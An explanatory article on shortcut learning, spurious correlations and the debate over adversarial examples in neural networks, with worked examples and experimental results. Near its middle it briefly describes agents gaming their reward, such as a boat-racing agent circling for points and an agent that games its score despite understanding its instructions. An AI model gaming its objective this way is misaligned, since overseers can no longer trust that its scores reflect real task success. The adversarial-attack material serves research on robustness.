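# Unexpected behaviour in deep learning from patterns designers did not anticipate

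## How a network can learn something other than what was meant

In deep learning, engineers build software from examples instead of writing out instructions. They show a neural network (a large adjustable mathematical function) many cases of a task, and an automatic procedure tunes it until its answers score well. The network can come to use any statistical relation in its training data or environment that raises the score, including relations that nobody on the team noticed. Its behaviour then surprises people, usually when conditions change and the relation no longer holds.

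Animal psychologists face the same difficulty. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by telling apart subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the colour discrimination disappeared. The story is an anecdote rather than a published experiment. It rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which was confirmed by email in 2019. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper by three of the same researchers in The Gradient, places the experiment in a lab at the University of Oxford.

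Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem with 4,000 training images, half showing a star and half a moon, on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers (each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before) reached 100% accuracy in training and also did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers placed the shapes at random across the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%. A network that had learned only where the shapes appear, not what they look like, would score about 50%, because a randomly placed shape lands in one of its old quarters half the time.

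People sort these pictures by shape. Shape is the intended rule, the one the designers had in mind, whether or not they wrote it down. Location is a shortcut, a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work.

### What training does

A network passes its input through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights, which start out random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and how this adjustment produces the features that the network detects without a programmer specifying them.

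A single number, the loss, measures the mistakes. For sorting images into categories the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that image is −log p. A network that gives a star a 90% chance of being a star incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that hedges at 50% incurs 0.69. Averaged over N training images, with w standing for all the weights, the loss is

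L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p_w(correct label of image i, given image i)

Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. For every weight, the procedure computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of those slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of images. The star-and-moon network went through its 4,000 images five times in batches of 100, for a total of 200 steps of a common variant of this method.

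The loss formula contains images, labels and the network's outputs, but no term for shape. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training images therefore have the same loss, however they produce those outputs. The designers could not simply add the missing term. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people mostly cannot formalise the solution they intend for complex problems, which is why they use learning from examples.

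Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. The system, usually called an agent, takes actions, and its environment or a grader returns a number. Training makes the actions that led to a higher total more likely. Developers of language models use this in the later stages of training, rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers that pass a program's checks in mathematics and coding. Like a loss, a reward does not measure whether the system is learning what its designer meant. Someone who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces may get a program that captures many pieces but loses the game.

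### What a test can separate

Before trusting a network, engineers test it on examples it has not seen. They usually shuffle the available data, train on one part and test on the rest. In this same-distribution test (or "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and are sampled the same way. A shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, uses examples drawn differently, so that some of the training regularities no longer hold, as in the test with scattered stars and moons.

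Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network might implement into four classes, each lying inside the one before.

- All possible rules. Most are useless, such as "answer star whenever the image contains a white pixel", since moons have white pixels too.
- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these merely memorise the examples, and they fail on new images of the same kind (overfitting).
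- Rules that also pass a same-distribution test. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
- The intended rule, which goes on working when the data shift.

A same-distribution test is good at exposing memorisation, but it cannot show whether a network has learned location or shape. As long as every star sits in a star quarter, the two rules give the same answer on every image the sampling process can produce, so their scores are equal however large the test set is.

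In real data, some cows do stand on beaches. But if two rules disagree on only a fraction ε of the examples that the process generates, their expected accuracies cannot differ by more than ε. If one photograph in a hundred breaks the link between cows and grass, a grass detector's expected accuracy is at most one percentage point below that of a true cow detector, a gap that is easy to overlook in a good result. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the practical point that held-out data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so standard accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise.

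Shifted tests do better, though each one rules out only the shortcuts that its shift breaks. The second network in the star-and-moon experiment was a convolutional one, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture and then averages the results over all positions. This discards most of the information about where a shape sits, and the network scored 100% both in training and with the shapes scattered. The network may have learned shape, but counting white pixels would have given the same score, because moving a shape does not change how many white pixels it has. Ruling that out would require varying the sizes as well, a test that Geirhos and colleagues suggest.

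### The tank story, and better ones

Many introductions to this subject use a different example, in which an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. The network passes its test but fails on new pictures, because the photographer had shot the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine. Nobody has traced this story to a source. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen (2011) collected many versions, in print since 1992, which disagree about the decade, the army, and whether the network had relied on cloud, shadow or badly developed film. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network had only separated bright pictures from dim ones. His suggestion was reasonable, but apparently no one ever showed that it was correct. The researchers who Branwen believes gave the talk had already considered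 how to filter absolute brightness out of their images.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The students worked through one box, and so one class, at a time, and bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a saliency map, an image marking the pixels that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

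The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, counted 543 papers citing it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language.) The researchers trained a speech network on the recordings and got 97.2% accuracy, suspiciously far above the 80% or so that similar datasets gave. When they removed all the speech and joined the silent stretches end to end, so that the length of the pauses could not help, accuracy was 98.9%. In another run, they trained the network on the participants' voices and tested it on the interviewers' voices, and it still got the participant's diagnosis right 83.1% of the time. After they removed steady background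 noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and 82% on the full recordings. The network had been using traces of the recording conditions, which happened to differ between patients and healthy volunteers.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same fault in five other clinical speech datasets and report that silence often did as well as the full recording, or better, but the evidence for this is uneven. In one dataset, on the speech disorder dysarthria, silence scored 0.90 against 0.87 for full audio (where 1 is perfect), but the dataset has only 15 speakers, and the fifth held out for testing is about three people. Another dataset has no healthy speakers, and its classifier predicted the recording site, which one would expect silence to reveal. In a Parkinson's dataset, with the same type of features, silence did much worse than speech,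 scoring 0.46 against 0.74.

Branwen debunks the tank story and also doubts that biased datasets are a very serious problem in practice, because if they were, people would have plenty of real failures to cite and wouldn't need a fable. The Pitt corpus is some reason to disagree, but it is a research benchmark rather than a product used in clinics, so it doesn't show how often such faults survive into deployed systems.

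### Four explanations

Why does this happen? Researchers have given four main answers.

In some cases, the network has learned a pattern that does hold in its data. The position of the star and the hiss on the recording did predict the label. So did the non-robust features that some image classifiers use, which are patterns that a change too small for people to notice can reverse.

Another explanation is that training favours patterns that a network can extract easily. When a simple pattern and a complex one can both be used for prediction, the network tends to learn the simple one, even if the complex one predicts as well or better. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

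A third answer is that the data do not single out the intended rule. Many rules fit the examples and pass the same tests equally well, so passing those tests does not show that the network has learned the rule the designers wanted.

The last answer is that the objective is at fault, because designers optimise something they can measure instead of what they want, and the system delivers what they measure. The usual example is a boat-racing agent that circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race.

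These can all be true of one network. In the star-and-moon problem, location predicted the label, the fully connected network evidently found location easier to use than shape, the images were compatible with either rule, and the loss scored only the labels. Much of the disagreement is about which of these facts explains the result, and therefore what would have to change to get a different one.

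If a network simply reflected its data, it would rely on each feature according to how well that feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that standard vision networks rely on incidental features more than their predictive value alone would justify, which is evidence that the data don't fully explain what a network learns. It is less clear whether the ease of extracting a feature explains the rest. The Gradient article holds that location and shape were both valid solutions, with "no reason to expect the neural network to prefer one over the other", yet the paper behind it concludes that deep networks always learn the easiest solution. Retraining a network from new random weights could help resolve this conflict, since every run should produce the same shortcut if ease decides, but runs may differ if the network has no preference. *On Measuring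 Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) still described it as unclear which correlations networks capture during training, and how.

The explanations also differ on which remedies should work. More varied data should help when the training examples fit more than one rule, but not when the reward is badly chosen, which Branwen argues no amount of data can repair. Larger models might stop using crude shortcuts, or they might find subtler ones. People also disagree about whether an unanticipated pattern is always an error, since it may be a real feature of the world that people had missed. When an AI agent can describe its instructions accurately but still games its score, it matters whether it misread the task or represented it correctly and disregarded it.

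## First view: the network is right about its data

Suppose a network has to sort equal numbers of cow and camel photographs by animal. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the animal, with grass for cows and sand for camels. The network can also read the animal's shape, and it does so correctly 90% of the time. The two cues err independently, so an unusual background does not make the shape harder to read. What should the network answer when it reads a cow's shape on sand?

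By Bayes' rule, a background that is right 95% of the time makes its animal 19 times as likely as the other one (0.95/0.05). A shape that is right 90% of the time makes its animal 9 times as likely (0.90/0.10). Taking logarithms turns these odds into weights that one can add and subtract:

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

The background has the larger weight, so the best answer is "camel", which will be right about 68% of the time. The background is also the better guide whenever the two cues conflict. They conflict in 14% of the photographs, with the background right in 9.5% and the shape right in 4.5%. On photographs of the same kind, a classifier that always follows the background scores 95%, one that always follows the shape scores 90%, and no way of combining the two beats 95%. If someone assigns the backgrounds at random, the background classifier's score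 falls to 50%, while the shape classifier still scores 90%.

Nothing went wrong in training here. The optimal classifier uses the shape to set its confidence, which should be 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict, but the shape never changes its answer. Anyone surprised by the 50% expected backgrounds not to matter, but neither the data nor the loss contained that expectation. On this view the network is a statistically faithful learner, meaning that its outputs reflect relations that hold in its training data, whether or not anybody wanted it to use them.

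A faithful learner does not always take the shortcut, and how badly it fails depends on what else it can use in the image. If the network could detect two independent shape cues, such as the head and the legs, each correct 90% of the time, their combined weight of 4.39 would outweigh the background. The optimal classifier would then score 98.1% on similar photographs and 90% on photographs with random backgrounds.

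### Reproducing the errors in the labels

A network can be faithful to its data in a more exact sense, by reproducing the pattern of errors in its labels. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, which corrupted only 3% of all labels. The network never received a label for "cat". Once it had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, it classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, and its classification of other animals was largely unaffected.

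Engineers usually check generalisation by comparing one number, the error rate, on training and test images. Nakkiran and Bansal compare the whole pattern of inputs and answers. Let T be any function that takes an image x and the network's answer f(x) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The network generalises "distributionally" if

average of T(x, f(x)) over training images ≈ average of T(x, f(x)) over test images

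for a large family of such functions at once. Choosing "is the answer wrong?" as T gives ordinary generalisation. Choosing "is this a cat that the network calls an object?" gives the result above. A network that fits its training set perfectly outputs exactly the training labels there, so on new images its answers should have the same statistics as the labels, mistakes and all.

This cannot hold for every T, or the network would never make an error of its own. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that it holds for any division of the images that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. A fully connected network cannot properly tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and it does not reproduce the cat errors. A network whose training stops early does not reproduce them either, because it never fits the wrong labels. AlexNet, an early image network, gets only 56.5% of test images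 right on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. But 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet are terriers, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though it is often wrong about which ones. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for classifiers that copy the label of the most similar training example, but the support for neural networks is experimental.

This result does not fit well with the cows and camels example. An optimal classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of the cats carry that label, but the trained network did not. An optimal classifier would likewise call every photograph with grass a cow, whereas a network of the kind Nakkiran and Bansal studied should do so for about 95% of them. So "right about its data" can mean giving the most probable answer or reproducing the proportions in the labels, and a network that fits every label comes closer to the second.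 Matching proportions do not reveal which cue the network uses, because a perfect cow detector would also call 95% of the grass photographs cows.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The boldest version of the view goes beyond visible features such as backgrounds to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), such an alteration exists for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, and a person can hardly see it. Random noise has to be much stronger to have the same effect. An attacker searches for the alteration, usually by gradient descent on the pixels instead of the weights, while keeping the image within a small fixed distance of the original.

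In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn faint patterns in ordinary images because those patterns do help predict the class, and that adversarial alterations reverse them. Researchers had previously treated adversarial examples mostly as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the strange geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

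Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if on average over the data

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

With grass as +1 and sand as −1, the background in the cow and camel example has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the shape has 0.80. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way on average after an adversary has made the worst change δ in a permitted set Δ:

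E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition even with γ = 0. A feature can be robust without being one the designers intended. Grass, for example, is a robust feature because no invisible change to an image turns a meadow into a desert.

Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Adversarial training replaces every training image at each step with the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, so a pattern that such an alteration can reverse no longer helps.

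### Taking the patterns apart

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the data should produce a sturdier network without any change to the training method. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by building a "robustified" training set:

1. They trained a network adversarially and recorded, for each training image, the activity in its last layer before the output.
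2. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activity.
3. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image whose activity it now matched.

The original content of each randomly chosen image is unrelated to its new label, so only the features that the robust network used should still predict that label. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then used standard training to train new networks on each set and tested them on unmodified photographs.

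| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the data produced a good part of the robustness that normally requires adversarial training, though far from all of it.

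Their better-known experiment did the opposite and kept only the fragile patterns. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong. The target was picked at random from all the classes in the random-label set and was always the next class on the list in the shifted-label set, so every cat in the shifted-label set was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

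New networks trained only on these images were tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They scored 63.3% after training on the random-label set and 43.7% after training on the shifted-label set, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The lower figure is more remarkable. In the shifted-label set, what a person sees does predict the label, since every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned only this rule would label real cats "deer" and score about zero on the test. The network got 43.7% because it had also learned the faint deer pattern in those pictures, which real deer share.

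Ilyas and colleagues also worked through a case simple enough to calculate. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread Σ, a matrix recording how much the points vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

predicted label = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

which weights each direction by how far apart the classes are, divided by how noisy that direction is. A direction in which the classes barely differ can get a very large weight if it has even less noise.

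In a simple example, each point has two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. Used alone, the first coordinate gives 84% accuracy and the second 98%, and the formula gives them weights of 1 and 40. A typical positive point scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering its second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, which changes the predicted class. The same change to the first coordinate would lower the score by only 0.2. A change of 0.2 in the second coordinate is four standard deviations, so it is large relative to the spread of the data and small only by the adversary's measure, which treats all directions alike.

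In the paper's general theorem, vulnerability likewise comes from a mismatch between these two measures of distance. For a given total variance, it is smallest when the noise is equal in all directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if directions with little noise were noisier than they are, which in this setting lowers its accuracy. Because people choose one of the two measures, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon".

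### Objections to the mislabelled sets

Researchers tested these claims within months. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace attributes this to distillation, meaning that the mistakes carry information about the network that made them. If the first network labels a horse on a green background "frog", the new one can learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

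This makes good accuracy after training on wrong labels less surprising, but it does not account for the shifted-label result. In that experiment the labels followed a fixed rule, so they carried no information about the first network, and whatever the second network learned about real deer must have come through the invisible alterations. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) add that distilling a network's features is another description of their own hypothesis, because copied features give good accuracy on real photographs only if they predict real classes.

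Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised the concern that the alterations might also shift the robust features slightly, and that the new network might learn from this shift. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label rises from 0 to 0.1, which is a weak but usable signal. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement rises only from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the original class rather than the assigned label.

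Goh measured this leak with ten simple features that are provably robust. A classifier restricted to these features and trained on the random-label set scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, well above chance. On the shifted-label set it scored 6.8%, below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for their ImageNet classes. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the total than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. The 63.3% is therefore poor evidence about fragile patterns alone, and the case depends on the 43.7% from the shifted-label set.

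### Adversarial examples with nothing useful in them

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built image alterations that fool one network and carry no useful pattern. Each alteration was optimised to push the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks trained on the same task towards the correct one. The alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

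Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% on correct labels and 75.9% on shifted ones, so it had learned the visible rule, that cats are "deer", and little else. With images from a standard attack of the same strength, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network still relied more on the visible rule. That attack limits the change to any single colour value. Ilyas and colleagues used a kind of attack that limits the total size of the change. With that kind, the network relied slightly more on the fragile patterns, scoring 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. Whether networks rely more on the fragile patterns or the visible rule seems to depend on the details of the attack.

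Nakkiran constructed a toy problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A standard network, trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, misclassified images after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile while memorising the wrong labels.

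Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on inputs very close to them, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The objection is correct, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions are looser than their experiments. But a feature constructed this way would not have helped a network in the shifted-label set, where the robust feature it is based on would point to the wrong class.

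Engstrom and colleagues concede that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and say they never meant to deny it. They still claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough. How common each kind is remained an open question until Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to tell them apart. They train four more networks that differ from the one under attack only in their random starting weights. If an alteration changes those networks' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, it scores near 1 and counts as using features of the data. If their outputs barely change, it scores near 0 and counts as a bug.

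For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a normal image file. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs thus occur mainly with the weakest attacks, most of which fail. At 1/255, the network still classified 66.5% of images correctly. Bugs are also easy to undo. After random flips, crops and small rotations, about 86% of the images that Crawford and colleagues built as bugs went back to their correct class, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one.

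The two weaknesses respond differently to training methods, which is good evidence that they are distinct. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights that can change slightly with little rise in loss, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to disturb features of the data stayed at 0.38, the same as after ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

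Crawford and colleagues also replicated the mislabelled sets, getting 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Their result on the robustified set supports the original argument less. A network trained on that set kept only 2.0% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. If the set lacked fragile patterns, the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1, so the network had found fragile features in images that were supposed to have none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the dataset alone does not determine the features, because they also depend on how a network processes its input.

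Their own measure is limited for the same reason. All five networks share an architecture and training method, so a weakness common to that design would transfer between them and look like a feature of the data.

### Newer tests and a rival explanation

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on mislabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Robust features can leak into the random-label version of the experiment, so some of this accuracy may come from them.

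Their comparison of ordinary with adversarial training does not have that problem, and it resembles the example of the cows and camels. On tissue slides, ordinary training scored 88.6% and adversarial training 76.1%. When the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the scores fell to 24.9% and 45.8%. On retinal scans, the ordinary network led by 10 points on the original images and trailed by 33 on the altered ones. Fragile patterns increased accuracy while they held, but reduced it by more when they no longer did. Pneumonia was an exception, as adversarial training did not improve accuracy on the altered images. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the alterations were artificial, so real differences between hospitals might give a different result.

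Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition inside the network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Normally few features are active at once, so the interference is small. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps add up to a strong false signal for the target.

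In small models that store 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a model easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. Their explanation for the mislabelled sets is that the alterations encode overlapping traces of useful circuits. On that account, the faint deer pattern need not exist in photographs of deer. It would be a side effect of how networks store things like antlers and fur, and another network could learn from the pattern because it stores those things in a similar way.

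This is a serious alternative, and the shifted-label experiment cannot rule it out, because a network made the alterations. Experiments without any attack give better evidence that the patterns are in the images themselves. Engstrom and colleagues point to one in which networks learned to classify photographs from their finest detail alone, which looks meaningless to people.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used unaltered photographs, comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. A cue that usually helps and sometimes misleads would produce this kind of split, and the proportions happen to be close to the 9.5% and 4.5% for background and shape in the worked example. When Zhang and colleagues filtered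 out fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to as low as 23.7% on the images it alone had got right. On the images the adversarially trained network alone had got right, the ordinary network's accuracy rose from zero to as much as 31.8%. Some of that rise would probably follow from any disturbance, since these images were selected from those the ordinary network got wrong.

Other findings in the same study fit this view less well. If the misleading cue lay in the photograph, different networks should misclassify the same photographs, but the sets of misleading images for different architectures typically overlapped by less than 15%. Cropping 2% from the edges stopped 738 of the 2,140 misleading images from misleading the network and made 873 others misleading. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail of a misleading image onto another photograph, the network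 gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail rarely misled the network outside its original image, so it is hard to describe as a self-contained pattern that the network had correctly learned.

### How much of the view survives

The central finding has held up. Networks learn predictive patterns that people do not notice, and these patterns alone can give a network accuracy well above chance. It is harder to judge how much they matter in practice, because a pattern that works on its own may add little when better ones are present. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 to 12 points on the medical sets, which gives a rough estimate of what the fragile patterns add. Even that estimate may be too high, since adversarial training is harder to do well and could lower accuracy for other reasons.

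The stronger claim, that the data explain the behaviour, has not held up, because what counts as a useful pattern also depends on the learner. Networks trained on Nakkiran's black and white squares became fragile through memorisation, networks found fragile features in a dataset designed to exclude them, and different architectures fail on different photographs.

The cow and camel calculation has a similar gap. It assumes that a network weighs each cue only by how well the cue predicts the label, but real networks sometimes rely more on a cue that is easier to extract.

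## Second view: training favours the easiest pattern

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers. The first is 3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the second is 1 or −1. Either number alone gives the label every time, so a statistician would have no reason to prefer one of them. The classifier multiplies the numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its margin m, which measures how far an answer falls on the correct side, is the same for every example:

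m = 3w₁ + w₂

With two classes the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−m), and each step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

w₁ ← w₁ + 3ηs

w₂ ← w₂ + ηs, where s = 1/(1 + e^m)

If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂. The first number then contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin, while the second contributes only w₂. The ratio is nine because the first number is three times as large and therefore gets a weight three times as large. If the two numbers indicate different classes on a later example, the first determines the classifier's answer. Weights that used only the second number would have fitted the training data equally well, but gradient descent starting from zero never reaches them.

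On the second view, which pattern a network learns depends both on how reliably the pattern indicates the label (its predictivity) and on how easily the network can extract it from the input (its availability). For example, converting a length from metres to centimetres can change what a network learns, even though it adds no information.

### Gradient starvation

In these formulas, s is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6, after which both weights almost stop changing. At that point the second number contributes 0.46 to the margin. If the classifier had seen only the second number, the same amount of training (in very small steps) would have brought that contribution to 2.2. So the classifier learns the first number faster, which removes the error it would have learned the second from.

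*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data as the network represents them, and z₂* the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

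dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening feature 1 makes the network less responsive to feature 2. This provably happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of the two and both appear in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features, and a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights.

The effect also appears in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network then learned to use only horizontal position, with a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, other optimisers and several standard regularisers (techniques that discourage overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty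 on large outputs did restore it, by limiting the network's confidence so that the strong feature can't use up the whole gradient.

In the example with two numbers, the same penalty would not change the 9 to 1 split, because every training example pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1), whatever the loss. A preference can therefore arise without starvation, though starvation strengthens an existing one.

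### Networks that use one feature and ignore the rest

A split of 9 to 1 still leaves the weaker feature some influence, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found cases where it had none. The paper counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because all the positive examples lie on one side. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate in five bands.

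Their main artificial dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of one kind of feature among the test examples, which destroyed its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

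Shah and colleagues then tried images, placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard vision networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

A statistically faithful learner could also behave like this, since nothing in the data favours either feature. The next experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. Small fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data from the same distribution, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. The same networks scored 100% without the noisy feature, but with it present, a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings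 did not recover the lost accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also explain adversarial examples differently from Ilyas and colleagues. A network that used all 50 features would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once, but one that uses a single feature is fragile even if the data contain many robust alternatives. In the stacked images, 99.3% of the attack fell on the digit.

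These datasets are artificial, designed to make one feature much simpler than the others. In photographs, features differ in simplicity by degree, and nobody has a list of them. The researchers only conjecture that the result extends to real data.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

If availability itself matters, changing it should change what a network learns even when predictivity stays the same. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* tested this with two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature gave the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was at most as reliable. The researchers multiplied each quantity by a chosen factor and spread it over 100 input numbers. Raising the factor made a feature more available but no more informative.

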